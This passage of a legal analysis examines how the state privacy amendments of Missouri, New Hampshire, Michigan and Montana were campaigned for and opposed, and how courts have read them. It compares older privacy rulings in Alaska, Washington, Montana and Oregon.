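Missouri's amendment followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). Its supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Missouri, the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative network of state legislators, and United for Missouri, which paid for advertising. They mostly made modest arguments in public. In Common Dreams' *Missouri to Vote on Adding Phone, Email Privacy to State Constitution*, Jeffrey Mittman of the state ACLU compared email with letters,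 which the government already needed a warrant to read. Jeanne Kirkton, a Democratic state representative who wrote out the arguments on both sides for a local party group, gave a better reason. She wrote that courts might well extend the Fourth Amendment to electronic data eventually, but that with the amendment Missourians would not have to wait for them.

The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states to resist federal power, expected much more. Its spokesman Michael Maharrey said that clauses like Missouri's could "address a practical effect of federal spying" whatever Congress or the federal courts did. When New Hampshire voted four years later, the Tenth Amendment Center (2018) announced that the state's voters had "set the stage to undermine the federal surveillance state".

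Support for the Center's claim is hard to find in the amendment's wording, and, as Kerr pointed out during the Missouri campaign, a state constitution does not bind federal officers. The amendment could still hamper federal agencies indirectly, for example if Missouri's courts refused to admit evidence that federal agents had collected without a warrant and passed to local police. According to Ballotpedia, legislators in Missouri and three other states were trying around that time to ban the use in court of data collected without a warrant. But Amendment 9 has no such ban and does not mention federal agencies or shared data. The Center was in effect hoping that courts and later legislatures would build on the amendment.

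Michigan's amendment followed a dispute over phone searches. In 2008 the ACLU asked the Michigan State Police for records about its use of devices that copy the contents of a mobile phone. Three years later the police told the ACLU that the records would cost $544,680. After an outcry, the State Police announced that it used the devices only with a warrant or the owner's consent. It was unclear whether other departments followed the same rule. When Runestad's resolution reached the legislature, both the State Police and the ACLU testified in favour.

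Testimony to the Michigan legislature indicated that state and local officers already sought warrants as standard practice, so the amendment would mostly have held them to what they said they were doing. The House Fiscal Agency also reported that supporters wanted to protect data wherever it was stored, including in the cloud. Merissa Kovach of the Michigan ACLU told Ebert (2020), in *Michigan Passes Warrant Requirement for Electronic Data Searches*, that people would not have to wait years for a court case when "new technology down the road that we can't even imagine" arrived. But the words "electronic data" may not provide that protection against a technique that draws new conclusions from old data.

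Bogner, who sponsored Montana's amendment, said, "It probably won't change much, but I want to be 100% certain" (Kimbel-Sannit, 2022, *Montana's proposed digital privacy amendment, explained*). Montana already had statutes requiring warrants for phone location data, access to electronic devices and communications held by service providers, and legislators had just extended the last of these. The amendment would make the warrant principle harder to repeal. Kendall Cotton of the Frontier Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that without explicit constitutional protection legislators were playing "an endless game of whack-a-mole" with each new surveillance technology. The Montana chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, and the left-leaning Montana Public Interest Research Group, a student organisation, also backed the amendment.

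Such broad support partly reflects how little the wording required of anyone. In the same 2014 session in which Missouri's legislators approved Amendment 9, they failed to pass bills that would have restricted the storage and use of data from automated plate readers, required a warrant for the location of an electronic device, and, with some exceptions, prohibited the use of drones to gather evidence. Each bill specified something officers would have to stop doing or get permission to do, whereas legislators could vote to protect "electronic communications and data" without deciding whether that covered a plate-reader database.

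### Riley and the other objections

Opponents mainly argued that the Supreme Court had already made the amendment unnecessary. Missouri's House sent Amendment 9 to the voters on May 16, 2014. The Court decided *Riley*, the phone-search case, on June 25, and the vote was on August 5. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch wrote that the amendment might have been a good idea "right up until June 25" and warned against cluttering the constitution. The Joplin Globe and the Columbia Daily Tribune made similar arguments. The Southeast Missourian supported the measure but doubted it would do much. Support was lowest in the city of St. Louis, at about 62%, and in St. Louis County, at about 63%, though this may be unrelated to the Post-Dispatch's editorial.

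Schaaf replied, correctly, that *Riley* covered only mobile phones and that his amendment would cover more. But the repeated example of a laptop was weak, because a court that required a warrant to search a phone was very unlikely to let police search a laptop without one. The important gap was data held by companies, because the Court did not limit the third-party doctrine until *Carpenter*, four years later.

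Missouri's new words could have protected data held by companies, but its ballot question made this harder to argue. It asked voters to give electronic data the protection that papers already had, and under *Miller* a person had no Fourth Amendment claim over bank records held by the bank. On that reading, data held by a company would get very little protection. A supporter could answer that people keep far more with companies now than they did on paper in 1976, so the same protection has to cover more today. Neither the text nor the ballot question settles this. Kerr noted that Missouri's courts had interpreted the old clause to mirror the Fourth Amendment. He thought they might take the new words to mean something more, but that it was unclear what.

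The redundancy argument was stronger in Montana, because state law already provided much of the same protection. The lobbyist for the county attorneys, who prosecute most crimes there, told legislators that "A warrant is always required" and that the group saw no substantive change. The group took no position on the ballot measure. The Montana Association of Chiefs of Police opposed the bill in hearings, though its lobbyist called the opposition "soft". Bogner answered that the amount of data people generate would keep growing, and that it made sense to set up safeguards before anyone needed them. In the House, 22 Democrats and one Republican, former federal prosecutor Bill Mercer, voted against the bill.

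Opponents also worried that the amendments would do too much. Maria Chappelle-Nadal, the only Missouri senator to vote no, said the amendment might "hamstring the courts" when deciding what counts as a private communication. Jeff Roorda, a Missouri representative, feared that it would make it harder to catch people who prey on children online, and Montana's police chiefs raised a similar concern about internet crime. Some opponents made these objections while also claiming that the amendments changed nothing. The two positions are difficult to reconcile unless the real fear was uncertainty, since officers and prosecutors would have to guess how a court might interpret the new text.

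New Hampshire's broader text drew different opponents. Cornerstone Action, a conservative group opposed to abortion, urged a no vote because the amendment was not "abortion neutral". It feared that a court could find abortion rights in a general right to privacy. Article 2-b covers only intrusion in "private or personal information", which makes that reading hard to support, but the group evidently did not trust the limit. The Keene Sentinel, a local newspaper, objected that the clause did not provide for search warrants or protect the public's right to government records, and that nobody could know how a court would interpret "essential" or "inherent". The search clauses raised none of these problems because they already provide for warrants and do not mention privacy in general. A drafter who prefers the stand-alone design should expect both groups' objections and could answer them in the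 text.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

No state seems to have voted on a comparable amendment in 2025 or 2026, but legislators in several have proposed one. Nearly all of these proposals would create a general right to privacy. The Texas Legislature's *S.J.R. No. 24* (2025) would give residents a right to be free from governmental intrusion into their private lives, with an exception for public records and meetings like the one the Keene Sentinel wanted. Spears (2026) reported in *Wisconsin freshman Democrats propose privacy constitutional amendment* that Representative Andrew Hysell thought state officials had to act because the federal government was "failing" people. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, the Wisconsin resolution describes privacy as a necessary part of a free society and needs approval from two successive legislatures before it goes to voters.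 BillTrack50's *TN HJR0841* (2026) describes a similar proposal in Tennessee.

Two New York resolutions from December 2025 would add a right to privacy that "shall not be infringed". Both, as summarised by BillTrack50 (2025), would tell courts to consider the nature and extent of the information that might be obtained. A judge who followed that instruction would have to ask how much officers could learn from a plate-reader search or a linked database, and it would matter less whether each piece of data was public when they collected it. Neither resolution had got past committee by early February 2026.

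Citizens in Massachusetts tried to go further with the *Initiative Petition for a Constitutional Amendment for Privacy*, filed by Kirstin Beatty. It proposed a right to "ambient privacy" that would extend beyond the home and that the state could infringe only by showing a compelling interest. Its definition of data includes photographs, location tracking, gait recognition (identifying people by how they walk) and "observed and inferred data". That last phrase would cover conclusions a model draws about someone, which none of the four adopted texts mentions. People could sue over violations and could not be forced into arbitration.

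The Massachusetts text is an example of a drafter trying to cover everything. It also regulates private businesses, fingerprinting by employers and the terms on which utilities serve customers, and it makes an exception for contact details in the phone book. The drafter wrote "but but limited to" where they obviously meant "but not limited to", an error that would be hard to correct once voters had approved the text.

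The petition was intended for the November 2026 ballot, but Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts 2026 ballot measures* lists it among the measures that did not qualify. After sponsors collect the signatures, a quarter of the legislators must approve a citizens' amendment in two successive joint sessions. Amendments certified in September 2025 cannot reach voters before November 2028, according to *AG Campbell’s Office Certifies 44 Initiative Petitions* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025).

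A proposed constitutional amendment in Minnesota does name artificial intelligence, but for a different purpose. In March 2026, a bipartisan group of legislators introduced a bill to ask voters whether the constitution should state that AI has no right to free speech (Bomboy, 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*). The amendment would limit what AI companies and users can claim in court, but it would not restrain police departments. According to The Center Square, the same legislators also wanted to regulate government surveillance, but through ordinary bills that accompanied the amendment.

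## How courts have read the new words

Judges have rarely applied the four amendments. In 2025, New Hampshire's Supreme Court relied partly on Article 2-b in making it harder for criminal defendants to get an accuser's counselling records. In 2015, a Missouri appeals court held that Amendment 9 added nothing measurable to the Fourth Amendment. No prominent decision in Michigan or Montana depends on the new words.

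### Missouri

The effect of a new clause depends heavily on how a state's judges already treat the old one. Welling (2016), in *The False Hope of Missouri’s Amendment Nine*, places the states on a spectrum from strict lockstep with the Fourth Amendment to fully independent reading, as in Washington. North Dakota's courts fall in between because they accept that they could go further than federal law but had not done so when Welling wrote. Similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar reading, since Indiana's courts apply their own test to a search clause almost identical to the Fourth Amendment.

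Under lockstep, officers learn one set of rules, and state judges can draw on a large body of federal decisions. The disadvantage is that the US Supreme Court can change what a state's constitution means without the state's voters having any say.

Missouri courts firmly followed the lockstep approach. The state's Supreme Court called the two clauses "coextensive" in 1996 and again in 2014, and Welling found that no Missouri court had ever read the state clause as giving more protection.

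The first test of Missouri's 2014 amendment came within a year of the vote, in the Missouri Court of Appeals case *State ex rel. Koster v. Charter Communications, Inc* (2015). Chris Koster, the state's attorney general, was investigating telemarketers. He sent the phone and internet company Charter two civil investigative demands, which are written orders for information that his office can issue without going to a judge. One concerned a customer he suspected of breaking the state's no-call law, and the other concerned an unknown customer. Charter refused both, citing a federal statute on electronic communications and the amended clause. Koster then agreed to accept only basic subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address, connection records and means of payment.

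Charter argued that Amendment 9 showed "a clear public policy choice" to protect people's data from government harvesting. The trial judge ruled for Charter under the federal statute and did not address that argument. The appeals court addressed it and reversed the ruling.

The appeals judges accepted that the wording of Missouri's clause now differed from that of the Fourth Amendment, since it set conditions for warrants to access electronic data. But courts had protected electronic communications under the Fourth Amendment since *Katz*, and Missouri's own Supreme Court had applied the Fourth Amendment to computer data in 2011. The judges concluded that the amended clause was "not currently measurably more restrictive" on government than the federal one.

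The court then decided the case under the ordinary federal rules. Koster's demands were a search of Charter's business records, which counted as the company's "papers". Administrative demands of this kind don't need a warrant, but the recipient must be able to ask a judge to review them before complying. Missouri law gives recipients up to twenty days to do so. The demands were also relevant to the investigation and not too broad, so they were reasonable.

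Charter also argued that a warrant was necessary because its subscribers might face fines. The court answered that the company could not assert its subscribers' rights. This makes such a clause hard to rely on in practice, because the people whose data the government wants are usually absent from the case and may not know it exists.

The reasoning establishes that both clauses cover electronic data, but not that they protect it equally. Indiana's case law shows that two clauses can cover the same things but protect them to different extents. Charter could also have argued that voters don't usually amend a constitution to leave the law unchanged. But the ruling is narrow, because basic subscriber information is among the least revealing data a phone company holds. A case about a year of someone's movements would have put more pressure on the judges to explain their reasoning.

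It is hard to know how much weight to give "currently". The judges compared state and federal protection in May 2015, and their stated reason was that the Fourth Amendment already protected electronic data. If the US Supreme Court later withdrew some of that protection, this reason would no longer hold, and a Missourian could argue that Amendment 9 still guaranteed what federal law had guaranteed in 2015. But a court fully committed to lockstep would let state protection shrink along with federal protection, and the judges may have added "currently" only out of caution.

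Welling defends the ruling and argues that Amendment 9 should have only expressive effect. Missouri's courts had protected electronic data before the vote. In *State v. Sachs* (2012), an officer who had lawfully seized a running computer clicked on an icon to bring up a minimised program, and the court held that the click was a search. In *State v. Clampitt* (2012), the court protected a customer's text messages held by a phone company, comparing them to the contents of a sealed letter.

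In Welling's view, the real gap was the third-party doctrine, which applies equally to paper and electronic records. Adding "electronic data" to a list of protected things therefore doesn't settle whether a person keeps any claim over data that a company holds.

Welling makes a strong argument about the wording but a weaker one about what the courts should have done. Missouri's judges were free to abandon lockstep, as Welling acknowledges, and an amendment approved by three-quarters of voters was an obvious occasion to reconsider it. Welling also wrote before *Carpenter*, when the third-party doctrine looked much more settled than it does now.

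Missouri's courts have continued to describe the federal and state protections as "co-extensive". The Missouri Court of Appeals did so in *State v. McClain* (2024) without discussing the words that voters had added, though the facts gave it a good opportunity. In August 2021 St. Louis police suspected Prinshun McClain of three murders committed within 24 hours. Without a warrant, they got T-Mobile to send them the live location of his phone every fifteen minutes, along with 48 hours of call records. They then used a cell-site simulator, a device that detects nearby phones by imitating a phone mast, and found him in a closet in Illinois.

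The court noted that Missouri's courts had given no specific guidance on privacy in data from these simulators. The 2014 words could have provided some guidance, since a phone's live location is electronic data in the ordinary sense, but McClain argued his appeal under the Fourth Amendment. The judges assumed that he had a privacy interest but upheld the search under the emergency exception, because they regarded the suspect in three recent killings as a danger to life. That exception would probably have defeated a claim under the state clause too.

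### New Hampshire

Under a rule that goes back to *State v. Ball* (1983), the New Hampshire Supreme Court decides claims under the state constitution first and uses federal decisions only as an aid.

Trial judges were the first to apply Article 2-b. In *State v. Collins* (March 2019) and *State v. Hunter* (January 2020), they decided whether defendants had standing, meaning a privacy interest of their own that entitled them to challenge a search. Both judges held that the article protects an expectation of privacy and that the two-part *Katz* test determines whether someone has one. Under that reading, Article 2-b would add little to Article 19, the state's older search clause, which New Hampshire's courts already interpret with the *Katz* test. The reading is not settled, however, because trial-court orders do not bind other judges.

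The New Hampshire Supreme Court took up the issue in *State v. Fay* (2020). In June 2017 police with a warrant took more than seventy Great Danes from Christina Fay's house, with help from the Humane Society of the United States, which later used photographs of the search in its fundraising. A jury convicted her of animal cruelty. While her appeal was pending, Article 2-b took effect, and the court allowed her to add a claim under it.

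Fay argued that the article applied to her case even though the search took place before voters approved it. She said a right that is "natural, essential, and inherent" must have existed before then. The court found that phrase "ambiguous, at best". It adopted the rule used in most states, which presumes that constitutional amendments apply only to later events unless they clearly show otherwise.

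Fay also argued that Article 2-b should shape what counts as a reasonable expectation of privacy under Article 19. The court did not decide this question because police had searched her house with a warrant and nobody disputed that the house was private. Her broader privacy arguments failed because she had not raised them at trial.

The ruling on timing matters for surveillance because governments keep data for years. A driver could not use Article 2-b to challenge a town for photographing the driver's car in 2017. It is less clear whether the driver could object if police searched those photographs today. That depends on whether using stored data is a separate intrusion from collecting it, and no New Hampshire appeals court seems to have ruled on that question.

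Scherr and Kurk, who drafted Article 2-b, argue that "governmental intrusion" includes observing, collecting, retaining and using personal information, and that each of these requires either the person's consent or a compelling justification. They want courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The government would have to show a compelling interest and prove that it had no other way to serve that interest, not even a slower or more expensive one. They reject the *Katz* test for Article 2-b and ask judges to start with a "clean slate".

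In 2011 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the subscriber information held by their internet provider. Scherr and Kurk use this kind of data, which was also at issue in *Charter*, as an example. They think Article 2-b changed the rule, so that police would need a warrant or an established exception under Article 19, and would separately have to satisfy strict scrutiny under Article 2-b.

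### The ruling that used Article 2-b

The New Hampshire Supreme Court had already given Article 2-b real effect in *State v. Zarella* (2025) by the time Scherr and Kurk's article appeared. The state had charged Gene Zarella with sexual assault, and he wanted a judge to review his accuser's counselling, mental-health and medical records in private for anything that might help his defence. Private providers held the records. Under *State v. Cressey* (1993), he needed to show only a reasonable probability that they contained relevant and material information. The accuser and one of her counselling providers objected, citing both Article 2-b and medical privilege.

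The court ruled for the accuser and discarded that part of *Cressey*. It described the right in Article 2-b as fundamental and weighed it against Zarella's interest in the records. It found that he had no due-process right to records in private hands, because the government's duty to disclose evidence covers only what the government holds. Defendants must now meet stricter tests. For most therapy records, they must prove an "essential need", meaning that they have a compelling justification and no other reasonably available source. Courts must also notify the person concerned and allow time to object.

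*Zarella* is the best evidence so far that constitutional privacy text can change a result, but the case is difficult to apply to surveillance. The due-process point alone would have undermined *Cressey*, so Article 2-b may not have been decisive. The clause also protected a witness against a defendant, and the state's lawyers supported privacy. A judge weighing the clause against a police investigation would face much stronger arguments against privacy.

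The parties also agreed that therapy records are "private or personal information" and that a judge who reads them commits a "governmental intrusion". Those are the two issues that matter most in a surveillance case, but because neither was disputed, the court didn't have to say whether a number plate on a public road is personal information, or whether a computer that scans a file intrudes in the same way as a person who reads it.

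The ruling would still help a challenger because the court did not apply the *Katz* test or suggest that the accuser had lost her right by sharing her secrets with a private organisation. Under a strict third-party doctrine, that sharing would have been the first objection. A prosecutor could answer that state statutes already made these records confidential, but do not do the same for most data held by app companies.

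The "essential need" test falls somewhere between *Katz* and what the drafters wanted. The New Hampshire Supreme Court wrote that the search for relevant evidence may itself be a compelling justification, and police could nearly always claim that. The requirement to show that there was no reasonable alternative would be harder to meet. Plate readers and linked databases are often attractive because they save officers time, but saving time would do little to show that officers had no reasonable alternative.

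The state's Supreme Court has since ruled for a defendant over phone location data, though apparently on more traditional grounds. Fisher (2026), in *NH Supreme Court Rejects Warrantless Search in Reids’ Murders*, reports that the justices unanimously found that police violated the state constitution in the case of Logan Clegg, who is in prison for killing a retired couple near Concord. Six months after the murders, police got his phone's location from Verizon without a warrant. They said the request was urgent, but they already knew he had a ticket for a flight leaving 56 hours later, and a warrant would have taken only a few hours.

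Fisher does not say which article the court applied. Courts normally decide under a search clause whether an emergency excuses the lack of a warrant, so Article 19 is the likelier basis. The contrast with *McClain* probably comes more from the facts than from the constitutions, because the St. Louis police were looking for a man they suspected of three killings in the previous day.

The victory may not help Clegg. The justices left his conviction in place and told the trial judge to reconsider the evidence, which could still be admissible if police would inevitably have found it. In June the judge again refused to exclude it, according to NHPR's *Court denies Logan Clegg’s attempt to suppress evidence in Concord murder trial* (2026). The Concord Monitor (2026) reports that Clegg has appealed again.

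A lawsuit filed in September 2026 could resolve more of the open questions. Tenants are suing Concord's public housing authority over devices it began installing in their flats in 2024. According to the ACLU of New Hampshire's *Data Privacy* page, the devices record sound levels about once a minute, detect movement and can estimate how many phones are nearby. One device logged more than 140,000 movements in seven months. The authority keeps the data indefinitely.

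The tenants rely on both Article 19 and Article 2-b. Their claim fits the drafters' theory well because they object to the authority collecting and keeping the data, as well as to anything officials do with it. Nobody in the case is a criminal suspect, and no crime prompted the monitoring, so a judge would have to decide what the right means when the government's purpose is managing buildings. No ruling has been reported. The tenants may win under Article 19 alone, because courts protect the inside of a home more strongly than anything else. The judge may then not need to interpret Article 2-b.

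### Michigan and Montana

Michigan's best-known phone-search decision since its 2020 vote is *People v. Carson* (2025). The Michigan Supreme Court held that a warrant letting police look through everything on a theft suspect's phone was not particular enough under the Fourth Amendment. Michigan's new words require the same particularity in warrants for electronic data, so the state clause would also have supported this result.

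Michigan's courts usually give their search clause the same meaning as the Fourth Amendment unless they find a compelling reason to depart from it. They consider, among other factors, whether the wording differs, so a defence lawyer could argue that the 2020 amendment is itself a compelling reason. The reply would be the argument that succeeded in *Charter*, that federal law already covers electronic data and the new words merely confirm it. Michigan's courts have not settled the point.

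Montana's voters approved their amendment only in 2022, and cases take years to reach an appeals court. Its words may also stay unused because the section just before the search clause already protects individual privacy and forbids the state to infringe it without a compelling interest. Montana's Supreme Court was already using that right in disputes over electronic messages before the vote, as in *State v. Staker* (2021) and *State v. Mefford* (2022). A Montana defendant who wants more protection than federal law offers can rely on that section and decades of case law. The amendment's phrase "electronic data and communications" names the technology but doesn't set a stronger test.

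### Ballot questions and hearings as evidence

Judges normally start with the text of an amendment and look elsewhere if it is unclear. Because voters ratified the amendment, judges usually ask what voters would have understood it to mean. The ballot wording is good evidence because every voter had it in front of them. Official summaries and newspaper articles published before the vote come next, since at least some voters read them. Statements in legislative hearings show what legislators thought, though few voters will have seen them. Explanations that drafters write years later are the weakest evidence, because nobody could have relied on them when voting.

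Missouri's ballot question, which offered data the same security as papers, can support a narrow reading of the amendment. Welling also takes it as proof that supporters wrongly believed electronic data had no protection. Charter's side could have argued that if voters read on the ballot that the amendment would do something new, a court that gives the amendment no effect disappoints them, even if they misunderstood the law.

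The evidence from New Hampshire is also mixed. At the Senate hearing, Dan McGuire of the NH Liberty Alliance, an advocacy group, said the amendment would stop government from seeking a person's information from third parties, because "it doesn't matter where it is". Scherr testified that the state would have to show a compelling interest. Four days before the election, Kurk criticised the *Katz* test in the Union Leader newspaper, arguing that "courts and ordinary people don't think the same things are reasonable". All three statements support a right that goes beyond Article 19, and Kurk's is the most useful because voters could read it.

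But the House Judiciary Committee wrote in its statement of intent that personal data would have "the same protection" that physical things already had. A judge who relied on that statement could reasonably use the *Katz* test, as the trial judges did in *Collins* and *Hunter*. Scherr and Kurk quote the statement as evidence of the article's breadth. It supports a broad definition of information but weakens their argument for a stricter standard.

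The New Hampshire Department of Justice has itself supported the broader reading. Its *Brief for the State of New Hampshire* in *Fay* argued from the amendment's history that voters meant it to protect information that fell outside Article 19. This helped the state in that case because Article 19 already covered the search of Fay's house, but a defendant could now quote the argument against the state in a case about plate readers or purchased data.

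Lawyers have used this material much more than judges have. In *Zarella*, a victims' coalition, NHCADSV (2024), urged the court to choose a standard that matched the voters' intent. The court chose a stricter standard but took it from its own earlier cases on medical privilege and did not cite the hearings. The judges in *Charter* and *Fay* also interpreted the amendments without discussing ballot wording or hearings. A drafter who wants strict scrutiny would be unwise to rely on the legislative record to secure it.

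### Why there are so few rulings

Three explanations are plausible, and each leads to different advice for drafters. If judges are following federal law out of habit, new wording will keep failing until drafters include an instruction not to follow it. If lawyers are not raising the clauses, training them and bringing test cases might be enough. If federal law has caught up, the amendments are harmless but mostly unnecessary.

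Lockstep explains Missouri best. In *Charter*, the only known case there in which a party argued that the new words went further than the Fourth Amendment, that party lost. It can't explain New Hampshire, where the courts read the state constitution independently and gave the new article some effect.

*McClain* shows that lawyers sometimes leave the clause out, even when the police have taken exactly the kind of data that it names. This may be sensible, because after *Charter* a Missouri defence lawyer has little reason to spend pages of a brief on an argument that an appeals court has already rejected. But when lawyers omit the clause, the state's highest court is less likely to get a case in which it could reconsider the lockstep reading. In New Hampshire, defence lawyers, victims' lawyers and tenants' lawyers have all used Article 2-b, probably because they have not been discouraged in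 this way.

Federal law has caught up in some areas. The Missouri Court of Appeals gave this as its reason in *Charter*, and since *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* a defendant whose location data the police demanded from a company has a good federal argument. But that does not explain why no well-known case in the four states has used the new words against purchased data, live face recognition or the linking of government records. The most likely reason is that the people affected rarely find out.

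New Hampshire's experience is only weak evidence that a stand-alone privacy right works better than an amended search clause, because New Hampshire differs from Missouri in both its text and its judges' habits, and either could explain the results. Montana has independent courts and a clause that names electronic data, so a ruling there would show more clearly whether the wording matters. But Montana's lawyers would first have to rely on the 2022 wording, even though the older privacy right is easier to argue.

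## What courts have done with older, general privacy clauses

Montana's older privacy right, like clauses in several other states, protects privacy in general terms without mentioning technology. Under such clauses, courts in Alaska, Washington and Montana have restricted aerial photography, the reading of text messages and secret recording. Oregon's highest court similarly protected a year of internet browsing, under a search clause that doesn't mention privacy. Voters in California and Florida also added privacy to their state constitutions, but criminal defendants have gained very little from it.

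### Alaska: a zoom lens in a small plane

In 2012 an informant told the Alaska State Troopers that John McKelvey was growing marijuana on wooded land north of Fairbanks. Trees hid his house and translucent greenhouse from the ground. Two troopers flew past at about 600 feet, a quarter to half a mile away, and photographed the greenhouse through a lens that magnified it about nine times. The photos showed buckets of unidentifiable plants. The troopers used the photos and the tip to get a warrant to search the property.

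The police in *State v. McKelvey* (2024) would probably have won under federal law. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officers who looked down into a fenced yard from a plane had not conducted a search, because any passenger could have done the same. Justice Borghesan declined to follow that reasoning in *McKelvey*, and none of the other four Alaska justices dissented. Alaska's judges use the *Katz* test, but they treat the reasonableness of an expectation of privacy as a "value judgment" and ask whether unrestricted police use of a technique would leave people with too little privacy for "a free and open society". Alaskans added an explicit privacy right to their constitution in 1972, and Borghesan wrote that this right leads judges to read the search clause more generously.

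This approach mattered most when the state argued that anyone could buy the camera. Borghesan answered that if police may use whatever is on sale, constitutional protection will shrink as technology advances. He also refused to consider how little these particular photographs revealed, because the court judges a search by how much it could intrude. Both points would help someone challenging a plate-reader network, since private buyers can also get the cameras and most individual sightings reveal little.

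Under the court's narrow rule, police need a warrant to use aircraft together with vision-enhancing equipment to look at the land immediately around a home if the owner has shielded that land from view at ground level. The court did not decide whether police need a warrant for flights without such equipment. Justice Peter Maassen, joined by one colleague, would have required a warrant for any targeted surveillance of a home from the air. The clause names no technology, but the majority's rule does, so the rule leaves the same kind of gap that technology-specific text can leave. According to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court bars police zoom lens aerial photos of residents lawns*, the state's public safety department didn't expect the ruling to affect its drones, which it said already operated within the ruling's limits.

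*McKelvey* also left in place *Cowles v. State*, in which the same court had allowed a public employer to film a worker's desk with a hidden camera because members of the public could see the desk. That precedent hurts anyone challenging live face recognition. Borghesan distinguished it partly because people can fence a yard but can't block every view from the air without giving up their enjoyment of it. A challenger could make a similar argument about having to cover one's face on the street, though a court might well reply that a street is not a home.

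### Washington and Montana: who is reading the texts?

Washington's clause dates from 1889 and forbids disturbing anyone "in his private affairs" without authority of law. In 2009, Longview police arrested Daniel Lee for possessing heroin and kept his iPhone, which continued to receive messages. A detective posing as Lee answered one from Shawn Hinton, agreed to sell him heroin, and arrested him when he arrived. In *State v. Hinton* (2014), Justice Gonzalez wrote for the majority that the conversation was a private affair, and the court vacated Hinton's conviction.

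Under Washington's test, courts protect the privacy that people have held "and should be entitled to hold", whatever they have learned to expect from modern surveillance. Judges look at how the law has historically treated the interest and at the "nature and extent of the information" that officers might obtain. New York's 2025 resolutions would have courts consider much the same thing. Before *Hinton*, Washington's court had used this test to protect the numbers a person dials, bank records and motel registers. The U.S. Supreme Court had left the first two unprotected in *Smith* and *Miller*. "Private affairs" has therefore limited the third-party doctrine far more in Washington than "electronic data" has in Missouri.

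The test gives less protection to records that the government itself holds. In *State v. McKinney* (2002), the Washington court found no protected interest in the state's driver-licensing records, because they don't reveal intimate details of people's lives. An agency that used a model to link such records would cite *McKinney*. A challenger could answer that, because the test is based on the extent of the information, a judge can at least consider what the combined files reveal.

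The dissent in *Hinton* argued that constitutional rights are personal, so Hinton could not complain about a search of Lee's phone. The majority thought that Hinton had accepted the risk that Lee would betray him, but not the risk that police would take Lee's phone and read it. Under this reasoning, people have little protection if the friend they message cooperates with police. In *State v. Bowman* (2021), the Washington Supreme Court described *Hinton* as a case about messages "unlawfully searched" on an associate's phone.

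In 2018, Travis Staker answered an online advertisement for sex and agreed on a price by text with "Lily", who was a federal agent. Officers arrested him at a hotel in Bozeman. In *State v. Staker* (2021), Justice Sandefur wrote for a unanimous Montana Supreme Court that the state's privacy right did not protect Staker's messages, because reading them was not a search.

Staker had good precedents. Delegates to the 1972 convention that drafted the privacy right had worried about electronic surveillance, and one delegate could not conceive of any situation in Montana that would justify it. The Montana Supreme Court drew on those debates when it required warrants for secretly recording conversations in person (*State v. Goetz*, 2008) and by phone (*State v. Allen*, 2010). Federal law requires no warrant for such recordings if one participant consents. The Montana court had also treated thermal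 imaging of a home as a search in 1997, four years before the U.S. Supreme Court did.

Sandefur used the same history against Staker. He wrote that the delegates had worried about hidden monitoring, and that the court knew of no similar concern about undercover officers. The agent had intercepted nothing and was the person Staker wrote to. On that reasoning, police could probably have a chatbot play "Lily" with thousands of people at once. Judges look at which dangers the drafters had in mind, so a specific history can narrow a general right.

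The results in *Hinton* and *Staker* are compatible, since Hinton thought he was writing to someone he knew and Staker wrote to a stranger. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because Sandefur wrote that senders have no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages stored on another person's device, the argument Gonzalez had rejected. The two justices also relied on opposite rulings in the same Rhode Island case, Gonzalez on a 2012 trial court decision that protected the sender and Sandefur on the state supreme court's 2014 decision that did not.

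The defendant won Montana's other text-message case from before the state's data amendment, but the privacy clause may have made little difference. Bradley Mefford, a parolee who had broken his curfew, let an officer check a Facebook conversation to confirm that he had been messaging his daughter. The officer thought the woman in the profile picture looked too old to be her, opened the photo gallery and found what he believed was child pornography. In *State v. Mefford*, Justice Baker (2022) held that the consent covered only the conversation. The court was unanimous on that point, but it divided four to three in holding that the officer's power to supervise parolees did not justify the search either. It threw out the evidence.

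Baker relied on the Montana privacy right as well as on *Riley*, and she concluded that the search violated both the state and federal constitutions. The state did not dispute that Mefford had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his photos. The court decided the case six weeks before Montanans voted to add electronic data to their search clause, and it's hard to see what the new words would have added to the ruling.

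### Oregon: a year of browsing

Oregon's search clause is worded much like the Fourth Amendment. In 2018 the owner of an A&W restaurant in Lane County found that someone on its free Wi-Fi was visiting sites that the firewall had tagged as containing child abuse images. His technology consultant asked a police officer whether to block the user, and the officer told him to keep tracking instead. Over the next year the restaurant gave police 255,723 log entries and, later, much of the content of the user's unencrypted traffic, all without a warrant. The data led police to Randall De Witt Simons, who lived nearby. A judge convicted him on 15 counts, and he received a ten-year sentence.

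The state mainly argued that Simons knew the restaurant could monitor him and share what it found, because he had clicked to accept terms of service that allowed this. Justice James (2026), in *State v. De Witt Simons*, held for the Oregon Supreme Court that neither the public network nor the terms removed his right to privacy. People always reach the internet through some company, and nearly all such companies reserve the right to monitor users and cooperate with police. If those terms were decisive, almost nobody would have a right to privacy online.

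Oregon's court rejects the *Katz* test and protects "the privacy to which one has a right", whatever a particular person expects. It asks whether a practice would significantly impair people's freedom from scrutiny if the government could use it entirely at its own discretion, and social norms inform the answer. James thought anyone would be offended if another customer had logged people's browsing for a year. Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court also refused in *Chatrie* to treat opting in to a phone service as giving up privacy.

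Justice Stephen Bushong, who dissented in part, disagreed about the method. According to the Oregon Supreme Court's *Media Release* (2026), he thought Simons had no protected right under the court's traditional approach, but that the court should reconsider that approach in a future case. He agreed that the surveillance was unconstitutional under a new approach. The prosecutor dropped the case in April, according to KLCC (2026), a public radio station in Eugene.

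The opinion leaves two problems for a challenge to purchased data. First, the court did not decide whether terms saying that users consent to police monitoring would count as consent to a search, which would make a warrant unnecessary. Companies could easily add such terms. Second, Oregon's clause restricts only the government. Simons never challenged the owner's first report to police, and he won because the officer then directed the logging. A data broker that built its database before any agency called is more like the owner when he made that first report. But a police department with a standing subscription is more like the officer, because the test includes whether the state was "encouraging, or supporting" the private party's work.

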